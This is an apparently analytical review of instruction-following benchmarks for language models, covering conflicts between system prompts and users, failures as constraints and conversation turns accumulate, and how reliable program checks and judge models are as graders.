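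The objection to following both instructions depends on how the developer phrased the rule. IHEval has a strict version of the translation prompt, which forbids any other text, and a plain version, which simply asks for a translation. Solving a math problem violates the strict version, but a translation followed by a solution arguably does everything the developer and the user asked for under the plain one.

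Most of the failures would remain even if every disputed reply that did both were accepted. When models failed the formatting conflicts, 87% of the failures followed only the user's instruction, 10% blended the two instructions and 3% followed neither. On three tasks where the user asks for a different job, such as solving a math problem instead of translating it, 61% followed only the user, 9% carried out both instructions in full and another 10% blended them. In one blend, Claude 3 Sonnet had to list the verbs in a passage that came with a request for a Spanish translation, and it listed them in Spanish.

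A model should ask the user a question mainly when the answer could change what it ought to do. The user of the music app can't lift the developer's word limit, so asking them for permission to exceed it is pointless. Asking which part of the band's career to cover is useful, because the user can decide that.

When a user's own instructions conflict, the user has full authority to choose between them, and a question is often the best reply. Suppose the user wants at least ten songs with at least 15 words about each, within the same 100-word limit. Any two of these constraints can be met together, but not all three. The developer's limit stays, so the assistant must either list fewer songs or shorten the descriptions. A rule that favors the later instruction would keep one of the user's requirements, but the user may well prefer the other. *RankJudge* tells an assistant to point out a real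 conflict with an earlier directive and ask, which suits this situation much better than a conflict with the developer.

OpenAI's current guidance allows both kinds of response. Mowshowitz reports that, under this guidance, a model should cover all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can and seek clarification as needed. The guidance is compatible with IHEval because it addresses unclear requests, while IHEval's conflicts are mostly clear. A benchmark that scored clear and unclear conflicts by the same rule would penalize good judgment on one kind.

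Silently following the developer's instructions can also make the model look incompetent, because users who ask for 300 words and get 90 typically can't see the system prompt. OpenAI's 2025 edition says the model should typically ignore an instruction that doesn't apply, while Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with. For an ordinary chat assistant, a short explanation seems clearly better, provided it doesn't reveal anything the developer wants to keep private.

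### IH-Benchmark

Newer models do much better when the system prompt and the user conflict. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations five times on each scenario. The configurations' overall compliance scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, but half of each score comes from conflicts between the user and text returned by tools, which ordinary chat doesn't involve. On conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the mean score was 84.6%. Qwen3 235B, which had the lowest overall score, scored 60.4% on these conflicts and 5.4% on the tool conflicts.

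The table shows system-user results for six configurations, including the two categories closest to everyday chat.

| Model | All system-user conflicts | Format and wording | Permitted topics and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
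| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 62.0% | 72.6% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 93.8% |

Newer models have since replaced the leaders here. Models did worst overall, at 71.0%, on rules about which tools they may use. They did best at keeping to permitted topics, so the car dealer's assistant is now fairly unlikely to give gardening advice when a user asks for it.

A reply passes if it keeps the system prompt's rule, whether or not it helps the user, so a model can pass many of the tests by refusing. To check that models weren't refusing everything, McCauley and colleagues wrote 299 control scenarios with the same kinds of rules but user requests compatible with them. The mean score on these, reported separately from the main results, was 96.6%. A model that refused everything would have failed most of them. The controls can't show whether a model that keeps a rule under conflict also helps the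 user as much as the rule permits. The researchers measured that only for tool conflicts.

This scoring also differs from IHEval's in how it treats clarifying questions. The same question can count as obedience or disobedience depending on the system prompt. It passes if the prompt forbids a word and the question avoids it, but fails if the prompt requires particular content, because the question doesn't include that content.

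How the developer phrases a rule still matters a great deal. On 99 matched scenarios, mean compliance rose from 78.3% for a plainly stated rule to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model not to let users override it. A third version added instructions on how to refuse, and the mean fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% between the second and third versions. A model that kept the rule but declined in its own words failed the third version, so the lower scores don't show that models broke the original rule more often.

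Indirect conflicts were slightly harder than direct ones. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a direct request asks the model to say the word, while an indirect one might just ask for "a couple of examples". Mean compliance was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones, but Grok 4.20 fell by ten points, from 96.3% to 86.3%. Indirect requests are also more realistic, because most users who run into a system prompt's rule don't know it exists.

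Every task in IH-Benchmark has a single user turn. McCauley and colleagues left out longer conversations because they would have had to specify how a user or developer can legitimately update an instruction, how earlier actions affect later decisions, and what counts as compliance as the conversation develops. Without those rules, they argue, a falling score might reflect harder tasks, longer input or accumulated events rather than a failure to respect the hierarchy. They consider multi-turn conflicts a subject for a separate study.

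Their caution is reasonable, and multi-turn benchmarks such as EvolIF already address part of what they ask for, at least for changes made by one speaker. But a single-turn test leaves out the case IHEval's models handled worst, in which the user repeats a request after the model has already given in once. GPT-5.4's score of 98.3% measures only how well the model follows a developer's rule the first time a user pushes against it.

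## How failure grows with more constraints and longer conversations

When a reply breaks a rule from turn 1, the model may have lost track of the rule, or it may have kept track of every rule but failed to write one text that satisfies them all. Forgetting should get worse as a conversation lengthens, even with a single rule, while trouble combining rules should grow as rules are added, even if they all appear in the latest message. In most conversations, turns and rules increase together, so a falling score doesn't show which problem caused it.

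### How ComplexIF separates the two

ComplexIF sets the number of constraints and the number of turns independently. Xu and colleagues build each program-checked task in five steps:

1. A language model reduces a request from an existing dataset to its bare topic, removing every rule about the output.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from IFBench, each with its own checker.
3. A simulated user plans four to ten messages about the topic, and a language model works the constraints into them. The first constraint always goes into the opening message. If the rewriting changes a number or a quoted phrase, the system discards the task.
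4. A strong model (GPT-5.4 for most tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 for the rest) plays the assistant, and the simulated user adapts its messages to the replies.
5. The strong model writes up to eight final replies. The task survives if at least one of them satisfies every constraint.

After rebalancing, 1,245 tasks remain, spread evenly over the seven conversation lengths. Of these, 573 have one constraint, 457 have two and 215 have three.

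A task that passes the filter isn't necessarily easy for the model that solved it. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, its chance of at least one success in eight tries is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

Each of the 14 tested models receives the same prewritten conversation and writes only the last reply.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
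| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Mean of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

The closed models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off, so the comparison favors the closed models. Every model did worse with each added constraint. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one, and the two Gemini models passed about half as often.

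The task-level success rate fell because each extra constraint gave the models another chance to fail, not because individual constraints became harder to satisfy. On average, the models met 33.4% of individual constraints in one-constraint tasks, 40.1% in two-constraint tasks and 37.6% in three-constraint tasks.

The half of ComplexIF that tests semantic instructions has the same pattern at a much higher level. Models passed 75.7% of tasks with one to three rubric items but only 28.3% of those with 15 to 20. The share of individual items they satisfied stayed between 84% and 93%.

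### The arithmetic of several constraints

If failures were independent, as the rubric-length correction for AdvancedIF assumed, a model's pass rate for $k$ constraints would be $q^k$, where $q$ is its rate for one. With the average single-constraint rate of 33.4%, this gives

$$0.334^2 \approx 11\%, \qquad 0.334^3 \approx 4\%$$

The observed rates, 20.5% and 12.5%, are about two and three times as high. The reason is that $q$ is not the same everywhere. Suppose a model meets each constraint 60% of the time in half of the tasks and 10% of the time in the other half. Its average is 35%, which would predict 12% for two constraints. Its actual rate is the average of 36% and 1%, or 18.5%. In general,

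$$\mathrm{E}[q^2] = (\mathrm{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

so any variation in difficulty raises the share of tasks in which both constraints hold.

The published scores make it possible to estimate where the variation comes from.

| How to predict the task-level rate | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the average single-constraint rate | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Multiply each model's own single-constraint rate, then average | 12.3% | 5.0% |
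| Do the same with each model's rate on constraints in two- or three-constraint tasks | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Observed | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Differences between models explain only about one point of the gap. Differences between constraints explain more, at least in tasks with two constraints, because the constraints in these tasks are easier on average than those that appear alone. The filter probably causes much of this difference. A very hard constraint may pass the filter alone if the strong model meets it once in eight tries, but it rarely passes alongside two others.

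The remaining gap, about 3 points for two constraints and 6 for three, comes from differences between tasks. A similar calculation by Xu and colleagues found gaps of 3.0 and 6.0 points, which they attribute to tasks that make all their constraints hard to satisfy. They also examined 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models had answered. Of these, 36.0% were solved by none of the 14 models and only 3.9% were solved by all 14.

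The filter discards combinations that the strong model never solved, so the published decline is probably smaller than the one users see when they add constraints to ordinary requests.

### No effect of length up to ten turns

ComplexIF found no sign that models forget earlier constraints as a conversation grows longer. The share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could easily be zero. Models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

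Given the standard error, the test could also have missed a small amount of forgetting between four turns and ten, but not a large amount. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9.

One weakness is that the first constraint always appears at turn 1, so the length of the conversation and the distance to that constraint are the same thing. Another is that a strong model wrote the earlier replies. In the poem conversation, every earlier reply follows the rules, so the tested model has good examples to copy.

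### SEQUOR over 50 turns

Canaverde and colleagues tested much longer conversations in May 2026, using constraints that real users had given to chatbots, such as "Communicate completely in Dutch" and a ban on the word "and". They kept constraints that suited most tasks, that models did not satisfy by default, and that three judge models mostly agreed on. In each conversation, a simulated person asks 50 questions over a day. The tested model answers every question, and its own replies become part of the history.

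SEQUOR has 1,400 conversations in five regimes, which differ in when the constraints arrive. A reply counts as accurate only if it satisfies every constraint in force. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from turn 1 to turn 50.

| Regime | Constraints | Average drop, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One at turn 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Three at turn 1 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
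| Replace | A new one replaces the old one every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Add | One at turn 1, then another every ten turns, up to three | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Everything | Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

Replace and Add also have versions that change every five turns, and the paper's text gives an average drop of 63 for Add.

The abstract reports smaller drops of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, which are differences in points, not relative declines. They nearly match the drops of 10.5, 40.0 and 9.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, so they understate the average. The 40-point drop comes from the Add regime, where the model has one constraint to satisfy at turn 1 and three at turn 50. The abstract links it to several simultaneous constraints, but Gemini lost only 24.4 points when it received all three at once.

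The Single regime gives the clearest evidence of a decline over time because its number of constraints never changes. The larger drop for Tuples could occur without any extra forgetting. For instance, if accuracy on one constraint fell from 90% to 64% and failures were independent, the chance of meeting three constraints at once would fall from 73% to 26%, a loss of 47 points.

Conversation length alone does not seem to cause the failures either. In the Replace regime, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever a new constraint arrived, even at turn 41, but it then fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. By turn 50, nine turns after that constraint arrived, accuracy was 22.7 points below its turn-1 level.

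Distance from the rule can't explain why accuracy was lower in the ten-turn version of the Add regime than in Tuples. From turn 21, both have three constraints in force, and two of those in Add are more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. Another possible explanation is that models tend to copy their earlier replies. When a second constraint arrives at turn 11, the model's context already contains ten of its own replies written without that constraint.

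Some of the decline may come from truncation rather than forgetting. When a conversation outgrew a model's context limit, a sliding window cut off part of the history, which could include the message that stated the rule. GPT-OSS 120B's Single conversations averaged 95,000 tokens (word pieces), with wide variation, and most of the tested models have limits between 128,000 and 256,000. Truncation can't explain the average drop of 27 points in the Everything regime, where every constraint in force appeared within the previous 15 turns.

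### EvolIF and the patient user

EvolIF has no fixed length. Jia and colleagues give a simulated user a patience score $P$, which starts at 3 and changes after each reply:

$$P_t = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the reply satisfies every constraint} \\ P_{t-1} - 1 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The conversation ends when $P$ reaches 0, which takes three failures in a row. (The paper prints the two conditions the wrong way round, but its explanation is clear.) A model that fails twice, succeeds once and then fails twice more still has one point of patience left.

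Ten models took part in 150 conversations, with their own replies as history.

| Model | Turns before the user gives up | Fully correct turns | Longest correct run | Share of correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 48.2% |

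The last column pools all turns, so long conversations count for more. The paper's headline figure for GPT-5, 66.4%, gives each conversation equal weight.

These failures are far from independent. If a model failed each turn with a fixed probability $f$, the average number of turns before three consecutive failures would be

$$\frac{1 - f^3}{f^3(1-f)}$$

GPT-5 failed 27.1% of turns. If those failures were independent, its conversations would last about 68 turns on average, or about 36 if every conversation stopped at turn 50. They actually lasted 19.3 turns. The failures came in runs, probably in part because a constraint GPT-5 couldn't satisfy at one turn was often still in force at the next.

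Jia and colleagues also report that no model recovered from more than 30% of its failures, which they call a universal weakness. That result is partly due to the stopping rule. Each completed conversation must end with three failures in a row, so at least two failures are always followed by another. GPT-5 averaged 5.2 failures per conversation, of which 4.2 had a following turn, so it could have recovered from at most about half of those 4.2.

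The number of surviving conversations fell most steeply at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which the paper interprets as a shared limit on the complexity that models can track. The earlier drop is weak evidence for such a limit, because no conversation can end before the third reply and the hardest ones tend to end at the first opportunity. The later drop is harder to explain this way. But constraints also change and accumulate as a conversation continues, so EvolIF can't show whether the models forgot rules or failed to combine them.

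The gap between the models' scores narrows when the user is less patient. On a measure that adds up the share of constraints satisfied at each turn, GPT-5 scores 17.1 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 5.2 with a user patience of 3. If the user leaves after one failure, they score 7.0 and 2.0.

### Do the findings conflict?

ComplexIF suggests that conversation length doesn't matter, while SEQUOR suggests that it matters a great deal. Several differences in their designs could explain this.

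| | ComplexIF (program-checked) | SEQUOR | EvolIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4 to 10 | 50 | Until three failures in a row |
| Earlier replies | Written by a strong model | The tested model's own | The tested model's own |
| Replies graded | The last | All | All |
| Constraints in force | One to three, all permanent | One to three, some replaced | Added, changed and removed |
| Typical constraint | Exact control of form, such as a keyword at a set position | Style or format from real chats | Mostly form, with some style and audience |

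The range of lengths alone could hide a slow decline. SEQUOR's Single regime lost 26 points over 49 turns, or about 3 points per six turns if the loss was steady. ComplexIF's models also start from a much lower pass rate, because its constraints are hard to satisfy even when the user has just stated them. A proportional loss from that lower rate would be about one point, well within the margin of error.

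But slow decline doesn't explain the Replace regime, where the average model lost over 20 points within nine turns of receiving a constraint. ComplexIF also tests constraints over that many turns and would probably have detected a similar loss. The conversation history is a more likely explanation. At turn 50 in SEQUOR, a model's context contains dozens of its own replies, some of which break the current rule and many of which follow rules that no longer apply. In ComplexIF, the context contains a few replies from a strong model.

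The SysBench and Hy-MultiTurn experiments that replaced models' own earlier replies with better ones support this explanation. Nobody has yet run ComplexIF's tasks with both kinds of history, which would be the most direct test.

Current evidence suggests that the main difficulty in short conversations with a clean history is satisfying several constraints at once. In longer conversations, compliance also declines over time, and the model's own earlier replies probably cause much of the decline.

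### Requirements revealed one at a time

In the experiments described so far, the user adds rules about how to answer. Laban and Hayashi studied users who reveal the task itself in pieces, which they call shards. For example, one user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

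The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces, called shards. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. They ran each one ten times per model in three forms: the original instruction, the shards as a list in one message, and the shards over several turns. Scores with the list were 95.1% of the original score, so rewording the task explains little of the 39% average drop when the shards were spread over several turns.

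Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent across repeated runs of the same instruction. In the multi-turn form, a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, a measure of its best runs, fell by 16% on average. The gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points.

This loss can occur even in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause it.

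Forgetting can explain only part of the drop in multi-turn scores. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the requirements in one list and 59.1% when they were spread over several turns. When the user repeated every requirement in one last message, the score rose to 76.6%. That recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 lost points, but not the other 14.3, even though the model no longer had to remember requirements from earlier turns. Those turns, including the model's own premature answers, apparently still affected the result.

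Later work has found similar losses in newer models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tests eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 414 of these tasks. Their average accuracy fell from 91.7% in one message to 55.4% over several turns, a relative drop of 40%. Adding two messages that only clarified a requirement lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points.

Programming was an exception for some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% whether the task came in one message or over several turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. On database queries, five of the eight models scored above 90% in one message but only 42% or 43% over several turns. Such similar scores suggest that something in the test itself, such as the way each task's pieces are worded, prevents models from completing many of these tasks.

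*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users revise their goals during the conversation. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had more trouble as the changes became more complex. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents, put all the requirements in one prompt for cases that models consistently failed. Many of these cases became solvable, although none of the interventions it tested raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

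The main objection is that the simulated user doesn't tell the model when it has guessed wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models guess because training rewards giving helpful answers more than asking repeated questions. When the simulated user then supplies the next detail, the model may take this as approval of its guess. On this view, the failure is a misunderstanding between user and model, and larger models or better training alone can't remove it, because the model lacks information about what this particular user means.

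They are right that many real users would object to a wrong answer. But the argument about missing information applies mainly to the early turns. By the last turn the user has revealed every requirement, and models do well when they receive the same requirements as a list. The results also suggest that some models have largely learned to cope with this kind of conversation, at least in programming.

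### Fading attention to the system prompt

An older explanation for forgetting is that the model gives the system prompt less weight as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require French and the other a joyful tone. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a preset question and had a program score the answer.

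In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its conversation partner's system prompt, which it could not see but could infer from the partner's messages. This looks more like imitation than simple forgetting.

The researchers then measured attention in a smaller Llama 2 model. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that the model gives to token $i$ when it generates the next token after position $t$, the system prompt's share is

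$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{system prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

The measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would instead fall gradually as the conversation grew, and a 100-token system prompt would receive 10% after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000.

Li and colleagues call the link between attention and rule-breaking a hypothesis because they had only seen the two occur together. They found some causal support by forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt, which made it follow the prompt more consistently but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Among other models, a similar change helped Gemma 2 27B but hurt Gemma 7B.

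The decline may also stop. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service conversations settled at a stable level, and that reminders shifted that level. GPT-4o's fairly steady reliability after the first turn on SysBench is consistent with this.

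## Checking a reply with programs, rubrics and judge models

Every pass rate depends on the verifiers in the pass formula, which can make mistakes. The formula multiplies their verdicts, so one wrong 0 fails a reply that satisfies every constraint, and one wrong 1 can pass a reply that breaks one. Programs and judge models make different kinds of mistakes.

### Programs

A program check usually splits the reply into pieces, such as words or sentences, counts or compares them, and tests the result against a value from the instruction. To check the music app's word limit, for example, the program splits the reply at spaces, counts the words and returns 1 if there are fewer than 100. The same reply always gets the same score, and checking thousands of replies takes almost no computing time.

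A program's verdict is exact only for the rule the programmer wrote, which may differ slightly from the one the user had in mind. The check that failed Claude Opus 4.6's poem did not accept "Sea-light" as a repetition of "sea", although some readers would have. Xu and colleagues left four of IFBench's 58 constraint types out of ComplexIF because the checks for them didn't suit ordinary conversation. The check for one of these, on nested bullet points, rejects any reply with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single word in bold makes a reply fail.

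Updating a check can also change which replies pass. When Xu and colleagues updated their checks to IFBench's latest code, the sample replies that had shown three of the tasks to be solvable no longer passed. They kept the tasks, which now count as failures for every model. A very low pass rate can also come from a hard constraint rather than a broken check. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their attempts at a story whose 26 sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, but the two Gemini models succeeded in six of 62 tasks.

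IFEval's loose score, which ignores asterisks and the first or last line if that helps the reply pass, made little difference to GPT-4's result. It matters more for some newer models. On IFBench, which also has strict and loose scores, Gemma 4 12B satisfied every constraint in 37.0% of prompts under the strict check and 43.0% under the loose one. Qwen3.5 27B rose only from 44.0% to 44.7%, so its lead over Gemma shrank from 7 points to less than 2. But the loose check can also pass replies that break an instruction. For instance, if the user asks for no introduction, removing the first line can hide the one the model wrote.

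Some constraints are harder to check by program than they look. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. Counting the words is simple, but the program must first find the titles among the numbering, comments and introductory text. A request to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling is harder still to check, because the program would have to identify those adjectives.

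Benchmarks can combine programs with judge models. In the half of ComplexIF that tests mainly semantic instructions, programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 rubric items, such as whether a reply contains an emoji, and judge models check the rest.

### Turning a conversation into a question

Whoever writes a rubric item for the last reply in a conversation has to work out which earlier constraints still apply and what they imply for the latest request. For the MultiChallenge user whose girlfriend has a nut allergy, the rubric question is whether any of the dessert recipes contain nuts. A judge can answer it from the reply alone because the person who wrote the question has already connected the allergy to the dessert request.

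Sirdeshmukh and colleagues required every MultiChallenge question to work this way and specified that "yes" means the reply passes. Their printed version of the nut question breaks the second rule, because "yes" would mean that the recipes contain nuts. A scoring program that applied the rule literally would pass only the recipes with nuts. Asking "Are all the recipes free of nuts?" avoids the problem.

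Some constraints are harder to turn into a question that can be answered from one reply alone. To check that the playlist repeats no songs, the rubric writer would have to copy every song from the earlier replies into the question. AdvancedIF instead gives its judge the whole conversation, the reply and the rubric. The judge answers all the questions at once, then states whether the reply met every requirement.

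Even a good question doesn't supply the outside knowledge a judge needs. For the children's film festival, a judge model checking whether any film has a UK rating of 15 or 18 can ignore the conversation, but it still needs the films' ratings.

### Questions compared with whole conversations

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested how much the questions help by comparing a judge model's verdicts with the grades human raters had already given the six launch models' replies. In one setup, the judge received the reply and the question. In the other, it received the full conversation and general criteria for the category, such as what counts as forgetting an instruction.

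| Category | Agreement with people, using the question | Agreement with people, using the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 92.3% | 44.4% |
| Inference memory | 94.6% | 37.5% |
| Versioned editing | 94.9% | 31.8% |
| Self-coherence | 94.1% | 31.1% |
| Overall | 94.0% | 37.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly different overall figures, 93.91% and 36.01%.

The judge agreed with the human raters only 37.3% of the time. Because the raters failed about 77% of the replies, a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judge must therefore have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed. It was apparently making the same mistakes as the models it was grading. A model that doesn't account for a nut allergy when suggesting a dessert will probably pass another model's reply with the same error.

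The comparison also favored the questions, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose question was too hard for the judge. The 94% therefore applies to questions chosen partly because models could answer them. The judge was GPT-4o, an old model, and the researchers report the same conclusion with Claude. Newer models probably do much better with a whole conversation, although IF-RewardBench shows that they still have trouble with it.

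Human graders and the judge model gave similar scores on the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41.4% with human graders and 42.8% with the judge, and the six models ranked in the same order under both.

### Mistakes in rubrics

Even a perfect judge model gives the wrong verdict if the checklist item it is applying is wrong. Before using any checklist in IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues had people check it for five kinds of error: vague items, missing constraints, invented constraints, inaccurate paraphrases and expired constraints. Expired constraints are a particular risk in conversations. If the playlist rubric still banned the Beatles after the user had allowed them again, it would penalize a reply that correctly included them.

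A question can also refer to text outside the reply being graded. ComplexIF scores only the last reply, so Xu and colleagues removed 462 items that concerned a particular earlier reply or the whole conversation.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), on medical benchmarks, lists further defects, including items that combine several requirements and items that repeat one another. In a sample rubric from the data that He and colleagues used to train a judge model, one combined item requires each hiking trail's name to appear in a header that is bold, italic and underlined. The reply used only bold and got a "no", the same verdict as a reply with no formatting would get. This affects the constraint-level pass rate, which can't give partial credit within an item, but not the task-level rate, because the reply fails either way. Repeated items also distort the constraint-level rate by counting one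 mistake twice.

Models can write poor rubrics. For *C2* (2026), researchers examined rubrics from two models without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 33.8% of the 80 rubrics by Qwen3 8B ambiguous and found irrelevant criteria in 26.3%. After special training, the same model wrote ambiguous rubrics only 5.0% of the time, but the share demanding something the prompt had not requested rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. Making the questions more specific apparently also made them more likely to add requirements.

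These figures come from a small model and general prompts, so they probably overstate the problem in expert-written rubrics. For AdvancedIF, the expert who wrote the final message also wrote its rubric, which reduces the risk of misunderstanding, and other people then reviewed the rubric. But human review doesn't catch everything. Scale AI later revised about a fifth of MultiChallenge's tasks, partly to tighten their questions.

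### High accuracy can hide missed failures

He et al. compared several judge models with human experts on individual rubric items. OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge that AdvancedIF uses, agreed with the experts on 86.4% of items. But replies satisfy most items, so a judge can reach high accuracy without being good at finding failures.

A measure called F1 shows this more clearly. For failures, it combines the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that are correct with the share of real failures that the judge finds. If $c$ is the number of failures the judge correctly identifies and $e$ is its number of errors of either kind, then

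$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + e}$$

o3-mini's F1 was 0.916 for satisfied items but only 0.633 for failed ones. Together with its accuracy, these scores imply that out of 100 items, it correctly passed about 74, correctly failed about 12 and got about 14 wrong. The published scores don't separate missed failures from false alarms. If the errors were evenly split between the two, o3-mini found about 63% of the real failures.

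Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they identify failures. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was 84.6%, only 1.8 points below o3-mini's, but its F1 on failures was 0.506. The best judge in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, had an accuracy of 87.6% and an F1 of 0.685.

Small error rates on individual items add up in the task-level pass rate, because a reply must pass every item. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied item, a perfect reply graded on a ten-item rubric would pass about 82% of the time.

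### Replies written to obey or violate

Canaverde and colleagues found the opposite weakness when they chose a judge for SEQUOR. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one reply that obeyed the constraint and one that violated it. The chosen judge, GPT-OSS 120B, correctly classified 98.8% of the replies that violated the constraint but only 88.3% of those that obeyed it.

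The difference probably comes from how the replies were made. A model told to break a rule about answering in Dutch can write in English, whereas the failures in AdvancedIF are attempts to comply, many of which miss a single detail. The 88.3% may also be too low, because the researchers checked only some of the replies by hand. A few replies labelled as obedient may have broken the rule, and the judge would have been right to reject them.

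If the judge rejects about 12% of good replies, SEQUOR's accuracy figures are too low. A perfect model would score about 88% with one constraint and, if the errors were independent, about 69% with three. The measured decline over 50 turns is more trustworthy, although the judge's errors make it look smaller than it is, as long as the judge is equally reliable at every turn. With these error rates, a true drop of 30 points would appear as about 26, the average drop SEQUOR measured with a single constraint.

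SEQUOR's verdicts are also more consistent because it keeps only constraints on which three judge models mostly agreed. But this excludes some of the vague instructions that people give, such as "Write a creative response."

### Correcting agreement for chance

When no human verdicts are available, researchers can check whether different judges agree. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason as accuracy, so they often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

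$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual share of "yes" verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each pass 93% of items and agree on 95%. By chance they would both pass $0.93^2$ of the items and both fail $0.07^2$, for an expected agreement of 87%. Kappa is therefore

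$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.62$$

Two judges each fail 70 of 1,000 items, but only 45 of these items are failed by both. The judges agree on 95% of all items, yet each passes more than a third of the items that the other fails.

The same raw agreement can correspond to a quite different kappa on another benchmark, because chance agreement differs. People passed about a quarter of the MultiChallenge replies, so chance agreement is only about 64%, and the question-based judge's 94% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.83.

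### Three judges for the same replies

Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same replies to ComplexIF's mainly semantic tasks. The table shows the task-level pass rates each judge gave five of the 14 models.

| Model graded | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
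| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Mean of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

A model's score varied across the three judges by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. But all three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

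They agreed much less about individual items. Any two gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the items sent to a judge, but chance agreement was about 85%, so kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. Many of these disagreements probably cancel out over thousands of items, which would explain why the rankings are so similar.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-OSS 120B favors its own replies. It scored its own replies 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but it scored Qwen3.5 4B's replies 3.9 points higher, so they found no clear evidence of favoritism.

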